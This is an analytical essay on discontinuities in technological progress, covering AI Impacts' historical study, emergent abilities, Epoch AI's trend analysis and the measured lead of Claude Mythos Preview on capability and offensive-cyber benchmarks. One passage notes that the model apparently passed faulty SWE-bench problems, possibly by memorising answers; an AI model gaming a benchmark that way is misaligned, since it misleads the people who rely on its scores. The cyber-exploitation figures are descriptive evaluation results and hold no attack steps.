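These gains could look like one jump if many attempts finish together, because observers see only the best of them. In the exponential example, a sudden tenfold increase in the total number of attempts would produce a step of about 2.3 times the usual average. A step of ten times the average would require about 22,000 times as many attempts. With a power-law tail of exponent 2, the same 22,000-fold increase would multiply the best score by about 150.

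Jones's model predicts a more lasting change. In its simplest version, the number of new ingredients is proportional to the number of researchers, so ten times as many researchers would find records ten times as often for as long as the larger workforce remained. The increase would be smaller if researchers duplicated each other's work. For example, if output grew only with the square root of their number, records would come about three times as often.

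Erdil and Sevilla's fitted equation has no variable for effort. If making more attempts didn't change the equation's coefficients, records would come sooner, but each would still be the size the equation predicts for its place in the series.

Farmer and Lafond's equation doesn't include effort either, so its forecast would continue along the old trend. If faster research permanently changed μ, the trend would break, and the forecast would catch up only as data from later years entered the estimate.

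Under Wright's law, an older rule, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so progress would speed up as soon as production rose. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this rule with a trend over calendar time. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods made errors of similar size in the same direction. We would expect this if production grew at a steady rate, because cumulative production and calendar time would then predict the same fall in cost. The similarity of their past errors therefore gives little guidance about which method would work better after a sudden increase in effort.

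## How often past technologies jumped

From 2015 to 2020, AI Impacts searched the history of technology to see how often large jumps occurred, rather than estimating their frequency from a model as the work described so far does. Its investigation covers subjects from Egyptian pyramids to chess programs and remains the main source of numbers on the question.

### How AI Impacts chose and measured its trends

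AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. For each technology they investigated, the researchers looked for data on one or more measures. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, they looked at how many pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day and what the cleaning cost. They avoided measures that someone could construct to contain a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one street after a household there discovered a cheap grocer. Otherwise they followed no formal rule, and they dropped many suggestions because they could not find data. About fifty suggestions have not yet been investigated.

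The researchers usually treated the trend before each data point as linear or exponential, and favoured exponential when the choice was unclear. They did not search for curves that fitted better. They calculated the past rate of progress as the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch they had chosen.

A jump has to be larger to count as robust if the earlier trend is noisy, short or sparse, because the trend could then plausibly have continued in many ways. For example, the figures for European book production are fifty or a hundred years apart. Four of them were more than a century ahead of the best-guess curve, but none counted as robust, because estimates that far apart will sometimes miss a curve by a century.

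### What the investigation found

AI Impacts studied 38 trends in about 21 areas.

| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Robust, over 10 years | Robust, over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |

There are fewer events than discontinuities because one event can break several trends. The pyramid of Djoser, for example, broke both the trend for all structures and the trend for freestanding structures.

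On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were robust jumps of over a century of progress, and these jumps accounted for 14% of the trend's total progress. In the 12 trends with at least one such jump, they accounted for 38%. Most progress therefore came in smaller steps, even in a sample that the researchers had searched for jumps.

The data contain errors, and many of the judgments are subjective. Grace (2020), one of the project's researchers, wrote in the update *Discontinuous progress in history* that she expected more work to change many details but would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

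### Nuclear weapons, the telegraph and superconductors

In 1940, no explosive was twice as powerful as TNT for its weight. According to Grace (2015), *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT in 1945 and 5 million times as powerful in 1960. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump to the 1945 bomb equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts still got more than 3,000 years when it assumed a linear trend or left out early gunpowder. It attributes the jump to the enormous gap between nuclear and chemical energy, not directly to the chain reaction.

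Nuclear weapons did not clearly bring a sudden drop in the cost of explosive power. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The bombs of 1946 cost about $16,800 to manufacture for each ton of TNT they could replace, or $111,000 including development. This comparison is rough, because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the bombs built during the war cost about as much as firebombing for the same number of deaths, but by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper.

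The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, sped up short messages but not long ones. Ships had taken more than a week to carry a message across. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the speed of a 140-character message and finds a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But the cable took about 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed within weeks, and a second one in 1866 produced another jump, of 1,335 years.

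AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) uses a broader measure of communication, the amount of information a system can carry multiplied by the distance it can carry it. It finds no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015. The group has since acknowledged uncorrected errors in this study but thinks the conclusion probably stands.

The 1987 superconductor was a smaller jump, but progress stayed faster afterward. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature known rose slowly from 4.2 kelvin in 1911 to about 30 in 1986, roughly the limit physicists thought theory allowed. A new ceramic material then raised it above 90. At the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, this rise would have taken 140 years. Related materials soon reached even higher temperatures, and the record went on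 to rise by 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times as fast as before.

### The two AI trends

Neither AI trend contained a jump of more than ten years' progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that even the small jump in 2007 is easy to see. AlexNet, the neural network that won an important image-labelling contest in 2012 and helped start the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of trend, whether the researchers used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse.

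The AlexNet result is weak evidence because the contest was only two years old, so the earlier trend was very short. Error rates in the contest were also falling quickly. If an error rate of 30% is falling by three points a year, a linear trend reaches zero in ten years, so even a perfect system could be at most ten years ahead of the trend. AlexNet could therefore be a turning point for the field without counting as a discontinuity on this measure.

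### Which measures jumped

AI Impacts sorted its measures by what they describe. A "feature" is a desirable property that is not the main purpose of the activity, such as the size of a ship. A "performance proxy" is closer to the main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day.

| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump over 10 years | With a jump over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
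| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

If features and performance proxies were equally likely to have century-sized jumps, a gap as wide as 11 of 16 versus none of 6 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. That calculation treats the trends as independent, but they are not, since four of the 38 are different ways to measure the height of tall structures. The investigation also included three measures of overall value, such as the price of books. None of these jumped, but they were hard to measure, so the researchers could have missed a jump.

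Features may jump more easily because someone can improve one of them at the expense of everything else. In 1918, the German army's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air. The previous record known to AI Impacts was about one mile. The gun's shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly, and it could reliably hit only targets the size of a city. The army mainly wanted to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but never filled its holds with cargo.

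A score on one AI test may be like a feature in this respect, because a developer can train a system specifically for that test. Single benchmarks might then jump fairly often while the usefulness of AI rises smoothly. A score that combines many tasks, or the value of the work AI systems do, should be steadier. However, developers compete much harder over famous benchmarks than shipbuilders did over size. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* proposes that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for small improvements and find plenty. If so, progress on a narrow but popular benchmark could be smooth too. Grace lists the effect of effort among the questions the project had not tested.

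Some measures also jump because a technology has to meet a separate requirement before it is included. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner six years later. But aeroplanes could not set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first to cross without stopping, in 1919, was four times as fast as the best liner. The record speed for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate, even though aircraft had been improving in speed and range before then.

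An unpowered projectile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first intercontinental missile, in 1957, had to be about that fast to count towards the transatlantic speed record. Grace points out that anyone who watched rocket speeds could have predicted a jump in that record. An AI measure that counts only complete jobs could also jump, because a system doesn't register on it until it can do the whole job. Forecasters would get some warning if they also tracked how well systems did each part.

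### Problems with using the results as a base rate

Someone who knew nothing about AI might use these results to estimate how likely AI progress is to jump. But AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. It is hard to say how loose the bound is, because the suggestions about where to find jumps were not very accurate. For example, penicillin caused no jump in any measure of syphilis that the group checked, while many of the jumps the group found were in places where it was not particularly looking. The group also studied some trends for only part of their history, so it may have missed other jumps.

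A third of the trends had a robust jump of over a century's progress, but many of those trends cover hundreds or thousands of years. The average was about one such jump per trend per thousand years, or about a 1% chance per decade for any given trend. Applying the one-third figure to the next decade of AI would overestimate the historical rate about thirtyfold.

AI Impacts called the base rate of jumps "extremely low" when it argued against expecting one near AGI. At the time, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. After the larger count, Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not that common.

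#### The choice of curve

Whether a trend jumped can depend on how the researcher extends it. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the largest British warships had eleven jumps of over ten years if we expect linear or exponential growth, but none if we expect a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and reaches infinity at a fixed date. Expecting a hyperbola also shrinks the *Great Eastern*'s jump from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

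Although the hyperbola fits earlier ship sizes well enough to remove the jump, it predicts later sizes badly. It implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but by many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

An independent study, Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, puts the *Great Eastern* at only about 40 years, but it measures length instead of weight and counts the years until another ship was longer. Sempere also looked at the time it takes to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend if progress is measured in hours saved per year, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured as the percentage saved per year. The percentage is the better choice, since a trend that removes a fixed number of hours every year eventually predicts negative travel times.

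The number of jumps in land speed records also depends on the trend used for comparison. The records contain no jump of more than ten years' progress relative to a single linear trend, but four when the researchers divide them into several trends. All ten trends that looked linear at some dates and exponential at others had jumps, compared with about half of those with a consistent shape. Some of the 88 discontinuities may therefore come from extrapolating the wrong trend, although a real jump can also make a trend look irregular.

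#### Measures that start from zero

AI Impacts leaves out first steps from zero, so whether an invention can count as a jump depends on the measure. The balloon of 1784 produced a jump of 1,032 years in the height to which people could send an object, because earlier objects had set records, but it could not have produced a jump in the height of balloons. The investigation is therefore little evidence of how large the first step on a new measure tends to be. If AGI matters mainly through some ability that nobody has measured before, the base rate will cover it only if that ability also improves an older measure.

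### The objection that some measure is always smooth

Critics object that anyone who tries enough measures and time periods can find a combination that makes a technology's progress look smooth. Progress to nuclear weapons, for example, looks continuous if we measure cost instead of energy per weight. Even after a sudden AI takeoff, someone could compare each system with the one before and report that no single step was large. If every possible history counts as continuous, we can't predict anything from the claim that progress is continuous.

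AI Impacts replies that smooth measures are useful because they help people forecast. If the cost of explosives is more predictable than their power, planners can at least forecast the cost.

This is a good reply only if forecasters know beforehand which measure will stay smooth and care about what it measures. Someone who correctly predicted the cost of explosives in 1940 would not have foreseen that a single aircraft would soon be able to destroy a city. The freedom to choose a measure also helps those who want to find jumps, as the 140-character message shows. For AI, the remedy is to name the measure and the method of extrapolation before the results come in.

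### Comparison with the model of records

In the historical trends, about 1 data point in 70 was a robust jump of more than a century's worth of progress. Under Erdil and Sevilla's model, the chance of such a jump is about 1 in 360 million for an AI benchmark with a new record every four months.

Most of this difference comes from measuring jumps in years of progress. A century of progress equals 300 average improvements if records come three times a year, but only five if they come every 20 years. The next table applies the model's lognormal spread to slower series and subtracts the time since the last record.

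| Time between records | Improvement that puts a record 100 years ahead | Chance per record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 38 times the median | 1 in 2,600 |
| 10 years | 20 times | 1 in 350 |
| 20 years | 11 times | 1 in 72 |
| 50 years | 5 times | 1 in 17 |

If 1.4% of AI Impacts' data points are large robust jumps, and there is one such jump every thousand years, the data points are on average about 14 years apart. At that spacing, the model gives each data point about a 1 in 150 chance of being a large jump, roughly half the historical rate. This estimate is crude because the averages are rounded and combine very different trends. But the researchers favored trends that looked jumpy, which could easily account for a factor of two, so the two frequencies do not conflict.

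The sizes of the jumps are harder to reconcile with the model. Four of the ten events (the pyramid of Djoser, the two telegraph cables and nuclear weapons) were more than 1,000 years ahead of trend. If records are set every 20 years, the model implies that only about one in 1,000 jumps of more than 100 years should be that large. Very slow trends explain part of the excess. The height of the tallest structures took about 7,000 years to rise from 5 metres to 13, so even a modest increase could equal 1,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

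The jump to nuclear weapons was too large for slow earlier progress to explain. Over about a thousand years, the most powerful explosives had improved fourfold, from half the power of TNT to twice its power. The atomic bomb then multiplied the record by more than 2,000, which on a logarithmic scale is over five times all the earlier progress. Even if the earlier progress had come in only ten steps, the bomb would be about 100 times the median step, a size expected under the model only once in 100,000 records.

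Nuclear weapons and the telegraph each replaced one physical method with another. A distribution fitted to improvements on AI benchmarks may be accurate for ordinary improvements on those tests but a poor guide to such changes. Benchmark scores also cannot go above 100%, so the distribution may not apply to measures with no upper limit.

The model also leaves out trend breaks, which are sharp changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with breaks, and in 14 of them at least one break coincided with a discontinuity. If a break made the typical improvement 14 times as large, matching the speed-up in superconductors, about 60% of later improvements would be more than ten times the old median.

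If this pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards. Grace made the count quickly and thought it needed checking. The method may create some of the overlap, because when progress speeds up, the first record at the new pace can look like a jump relative to the old one.

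## Jumps measured in AI models, and how the yardstick affects them

Developers release new AI models every few weeks and test them on dozens of benchmarks, so AI progress is measured far more often than progress in most of the technologies AI Impacts studied. But the same model can be well above trend on one benchmark and on trend on another, partly because benchmarks convert performance into scores in different ways.

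Suppose a task has many steps, one mistake ruins the attempt, and each new model makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before.

| Model | Success per step | Ten-step task | Fifty-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% | Practically 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 6 | 98.75% | 88% | 53% |

Scores on the ten-step task rise fairly evenly. On the fifty-step task, the first three models score almost nothing, and the next three raise the score to 53%. The rate of mistakes fell by the same factor with each new model, but someone who saw only the fifty-step scores might conclude that the fourth model had acquired a new ability. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't solve the problem, because the fifty-step scores then improve most between the first two models and less each time after that, so the same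 progress looks like a slowdown.

The cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench shows this effect in recent models. Models try to turn each of 41 known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack, with up to 16 points for progress along the way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.6 points when prompted to keep trying. Claude Opus 5, released two months later, averaged 10.1. The average score less than doubled, but complete attacks rose from 2 to 99.

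### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they defined an ability as emergent if, on tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt, models did no better than chance up to a certain scale and far better beyond it.

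Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. When they replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, such as the loss (a measure of how little probability a model gives to the correct text), progress was mostly smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that they accepted some genuine jumps might remain.

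*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) describes a jump that fits their explanation well. Of 19 models tested on Korean reasoning problems, those trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. When the researchers looked at each step of the solutions, a trend fitted to the 14 weaker models correctly predicted how the five strongest would do on every step except the last. In one set of problems, the last step was a simple division, which the larger models are unlikely to have suddenly learned. The researchers attribute the jump to errors accumulating over the steps, as in the table above.

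Other jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares three scores on two multiple-choice tests: accuracy, the probability a model gives to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in its probabilities. All three improved sharply once a model's training loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* also reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly together in small models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that a continuous metric isn't enough, because a score also has to be judged against what mastery of the task would look like.

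So the choice of metric explains many of the reported jumps, but probably not all of them. Even where it does, a smooth underlying measure helps forecasters only if they know in advance what level it must reach before the task score starts to rise.

### Training runs that either succeed or fail

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that combines parts of both positions. They trained small language models hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random starting conditions. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs learning a general method and others failing.

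As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy both rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from the low cluster to the high one. Large models are too expensive to train repeatedly, so researchers usually train one model at each size. They are therefore likely to see the jump and miss the gradual change behind it.

For example, suppose the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If a developer trains one model at each size, there is a 57% chance that the series will contain a single clean switch from failure to success. The size at which the switch happens will depend partly on luck. The jump in ability is real for that series of models, but it is weak evidence of what another developer's models will do at the same sizes.

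The split persisted when Zhao and colleagues used continuous measures of error, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it. They also found a real threshold, with successful runs first appearing abruptly when the models reached three layers in one series and two attention heads per layer in another. These sizes were well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so the size at which a single series jumps can be a misleading guide to the minimum a skill requires.

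They found a similar split in a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its final layers in 80 different ways and retraining it on news text mixed with questions from the knowledge test MMLU. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, some runs still failed while others did at least as well as guessing, and above 20%, all reached about that level. The clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in multiple-choice format. Because that is a modest skill and these models are very small by current standards, the experiments show how a frontier model might jump, but not how often this happens.

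### The change that came with reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a lasting change in the trend instead of a single outlying model. It uses four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, an index built from the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, and the time horizon devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

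Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one allowed a single bend, and one had separate straight lines for reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024 and write out intermediate steps before they answer, and for other models. The other five allowed progress to keep accelerating, in the extreme case towards infinity at a fixed date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later results, then added one more observation and repeated this. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the data used for each fit. This penalises a flexible curve that matches the past closely but predicts badly.

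The separate lines gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models brought a trend break in both level and slope, with a one-off rise followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before.

The result is better evidence that progress sped up than of how it did. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data can't rule out continuing acceleration. Epoch AI also chose its candidate curves when it already knew that reasoning models were important, so the winning curve benefits somewhat from hindsight. And the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that developers made within a few months, including more computation when answering and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed.

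Frequent releases could not have produced the acceleration by themselves. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with daily values drawn along straight lines between records, so that a burst of releases would not count as faster progress, and reached the same overall conclusion. It used the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so exponential growth appears as a straight line and an acceleration means growth faster than exponential. On a graph in hours, even ordinary exponential growth would curve steeply upwards.

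WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not recently been training models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would have been hard to detect. Still, the three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

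### Claude Mythos Preview

The most discussed recent jump came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and initially released only to selected partners because of its ability to attack software. In the model's system card, which reports its test results, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI. It uses Epoch AI's method, but most of its hundreds of benchmarks are internal to Anthropic, so the scores are not comparable with the public ones.

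Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives the size of the jump. The eight models that had each advanced Anthropic's frontier in turn, up to Claude Opus 4.6, followed a line that rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line. Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend.

Anthropic also expressed the jump as a ratio of slopes, by splitting the trend at an earlier model and comparing the rate of progress after the split with the rate before it. The ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the split was. Most of this range has a simple cause. If a model is some number of months ahead of trend, the ratio is roughly

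1 + (months ahead ÷ months since the split)

With a five-month lead, a split two months before the model's release gives a ratio of about 3.5, and a split four and a half months before gives about 2.1. Because the ratio grows as the split moves closer to the release, the lead in months is the more stable figure for a single new model.

The lead is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. In June, Anthropic put the model's score at 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. If we apply an interval of that width to the original estimate, the lead is between about three and nine months.

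#### After Mythos Preview

Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the old trend line. That gap is equal to less than a month of progress and is within the margin of error. Opus 4.8, in May, was also on trend.

Claude Mythos 5 followed on 9 June and scored 161.3 points. Anthropic judged it to be about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. The two scores differ by 2.4 points, which is 64 days of progress at the old rate, and the models came out 63 days apart. The match is partly luck, since the error on each score is several points. But it fits Anthropic's reading that the trend had moved up once and then continued at its old slope. If each model had been speeding up work on the next, the gap above the old trend should have widened.

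The Opus models' return to trend ended in July, when Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 162.1. This was the first Opus score above the old trend line, and it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. Anthropic does not interpret this as another change of slope, but calls the picture inconclusive. At the old rate, a model released six weeks after Mythos 5 should have scored about 1.7 points higher. Opus 5 scored 0.8 points higher, which is consistent with the old line shifting up once and keeping its slope.

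#### The same model on the public index

*How good is Mythos?*, a blog post written about a month after the announcement, estimates how Mythos Preview would score on Epoch AI's public index. Using only the benchmarks that Epoch AI and Anthropic both reported, it estimates a score of 160.4, which is one month ahead of the trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a flawed programming benchmark with a better one and adding several others raises the estimate to two months ahead.

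These estimates are much smaller than five months, largely because Anthropic's line contains only its own models, while the public index also includes OpenAI's and Google's. A developer that has fallen behind can rise far above its own trend just by catching up. The benchmarks also matter. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the gain is about eight points on Anthropic's index but about five on the public one, going by the lower estimate. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and to tasks in which a model works on its own, while the top of Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics.

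Individual benchmarks differ even more. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without web search, up from a previous best of 46.4%. That put it only 1.2 months ahead of trend, because scores had been rising fast. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, Mythos Preview was ten months ahead, mainly because scores had barely moved for almost a year.

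The second result is suspect. OpenAI had found that at least 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so a model that solved only the valid problems would score at most about 84%. Mythos Preview scored 94%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty problems. It may have memorised some of the answers, although Anthropic argued that memorisation was not the main reason for the model's improvement. On the replacement benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the model was about three months ahead.

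Dates are another source of error. Analysts normally date a model by its general release, but they dated Mythos Preview by its announcement, before the public could use it. Dating it a month later shortens its lead by a month. A one-month error would not matter for a jump of several centuries in the history of ships, but for AI models it can be as large as the lead.

### How the estimates of cyber ability changed

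The two published estimates of Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity differ by a factor of about nine. *How good is Mythos?* fitted a trend to each suitable cyber benchmark and pooled the results. The median lead was 0.75 months for Mythos Preview (90th percentile 2.6) and 1.4 months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (90th percentile 4.8). In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks into a cyber index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 three months ahead (1 to 5).

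The results differ partly because testers used two versions of Mythos Preview. Some early results came from an internal checkpoint, saved before training was complete, which was close to GPT-5.5 in strength. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. When the blog post appeared, no model had completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute later reported that the April version completed it in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed.

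The tests had changed too. The blog post called CyberGym its strongest evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly on trend, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated, since some problems have unclear instructions. Newer, harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench, showed a gap that was not visible on the older ones.

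Epoch AI's estimate is better for the April version because it measures that version and uses tests on which scores could still rise. But it mainly measures the ability to exploit a known flaw. No unsaturated benchmark tested how well models find flaws in source code, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations had reported. In May the number was 262% above its 2025 level.

This increase doesn't show how much better the model was at searching, because spending on searches also rose steeply, and Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked software library, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the clear jump was in exploiting them.

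### Possible explanations for the jump

Todd considers four explanations. First, Mythos Preview might be a fluke or a case of catching up. Second, it might be the result of an unusually large increase in training computation. Third, it might have learned general skills that make ever longer tasks easy. Fourth, AI might already be speeding up Anthropic's research. He finds the first two most plausible but does not rule out the others.

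Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times the size. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes Mythos Preview's jump above the trend to its extra size, because Opus 4.7 was back on the trend line. He adds that Anthropic probably waited longer than usual before testing Mythos Preview. If size explains the jump, it brought forward progress that would otherwise have come later, and Anthropic could repeat it only with another equally sharp increase in size.

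Opus 5 complicates this account because it matched Mythos 5, although its class of model had been on trend until then. Its developer may have applied improvements made for the larger models to smaller ones, or Opus 5 may itself have been larger than its predecessors. The price and index scores aren't enough to tell which happened.

Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. The staff involved told the company in interviews that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. This is direct evidence, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic kept the details of the advance confidential, sharing more only with external reviewers. Anthropic's attribution is compatible with the size explanation, since a research advance may have made a larger model worthwhile.

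### Where the test limits the reading

METR's time horizon has become hard to interpret for the best models because its tasks are too short. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which success falls to 50%. If a model succeeds on more than half of even the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the data. Todd says the longest task is about 30 hours. He estimated from Anthropic's index that Mythos Preview's horizon would be around 40 hours, but METR reported only that an early version reached at least 16 hours. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

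If horizons double every four months, going from 16 to 40 hours takes about five months. METR might therefore be unable to measure a lead as large as the one on Anthropic's index.

Mythos 5 presented the same difficulty. METR ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported, in a passage quoted by Anthropic, that it could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR thought the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend, but it based this judgement partly on information from Anthropic.

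ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can always solve, had the opposite problem in its first months, when models scored close to zero. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best model scored 0.5% at its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September. Astra got that score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

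The next table extends a trend from the March and July scores and calculates how far ahead of it Astra was in September.

| Astra's score | Lead in percentage points | Lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 62.7%, standard harness | About 3 months | None |
| 99.9%, OpenAI's memory features | About 8 months | About 6 months |

Depending on the harness and the scale, the same model on the same day was anywhere from eight months ahead of trend to exactly on it. The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair comparison with other models, so the second row can't be used to measure progress. The choice of scale is still unsettled. Log-odds are usually better for scores near 0%, but two earlier scores barely establish a trend, and AI Impacts would not have counted a discontinuity based on them as robust.

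Even a change of hardware can alter the measured size of a jump. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos Preview originally achieved a 42-fold speedup and Opus 4.6 a 30-fold one. Anthropic later found that the result depended on which processor each run happened to use. When it repeated the test on identical processors, Opus 4.6 scored almost the same as before, but Mythos Preview achieved a 61-fold speedup. Its lead over Opus 4.6 grew from about 40% to almost 100%.

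### The jumps in months of progress

On AI Impacts' scale, the measurements of recent models come out as follows.

| Model and measure | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic's index | 5 | About 3 to 9 |
| Mythos Preview, public index (outside estimates) | 1 to 2 | −1 to 4.5 |
| Mythos Preview, Epoch AI's cyber index | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5, Epoch AI's cyber index | 3 | 1 to 5 |
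| Opus 4.7, Anthropic's index | 1 | Within error of zero |

The top of the widest range is 13 months, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. These figures are small mainly because the trend was already steep. At 13.6 points a year, a ten-year jump on Anthropic's index would be 136 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on that index, and Opus 5, from July 2026, scores 162. A ten-year jump would be more than four times that 32-point gain.

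Mythos Preview was a large step compared with other AI records, but not an extraordinary one. Between Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic's frontier advanced by an average of about 3.7 points per record. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, Mythos Preview added about eight points, or 2.2 times that average. If the sizes of improvements vary as much as Erdil and Sevilla found on AI benchmarks, about one in ten would be at least that large. The comparison is rough because they studied individual benchmarks, not a combined index.

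The size of a jump in months of progress is also a poor guide to its practical effects. Anthropic gave several models 250 attempts each to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed. Opus 4.8, which was on trend and was released in late May, produced a full working attack in 9% of its attempts. Mythos 5, released less than two weeks later, did so in 88%.

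## How takeoff can be fast without large jumps

Erdil and Sevilla's model covers the size of improvements but not how often they happen. If improvements stay small but come more and more often, AI could go from human level to far above it in months.

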